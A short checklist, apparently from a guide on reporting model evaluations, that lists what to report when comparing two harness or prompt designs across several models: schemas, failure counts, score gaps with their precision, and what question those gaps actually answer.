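- **Schema:** the output format, tools and instructions that each model received in each arm, with the harness version and any adaptations.
- **Failure counts per arm:** malformed outputs, early stops, time-outs, crashes and excluded runs, with a note on how each affects the score.
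- **Gaps and their precision:** each model's gap with its interval, the interaction, and the smallest interaction that the experiment could reliably detect.
- **The question that the gap answers:** which arm works better with this checkpoint, or which works better on average over the models tested. Without retraining, the scores give only indirect evidence about what each design could reach with a model trained for it.
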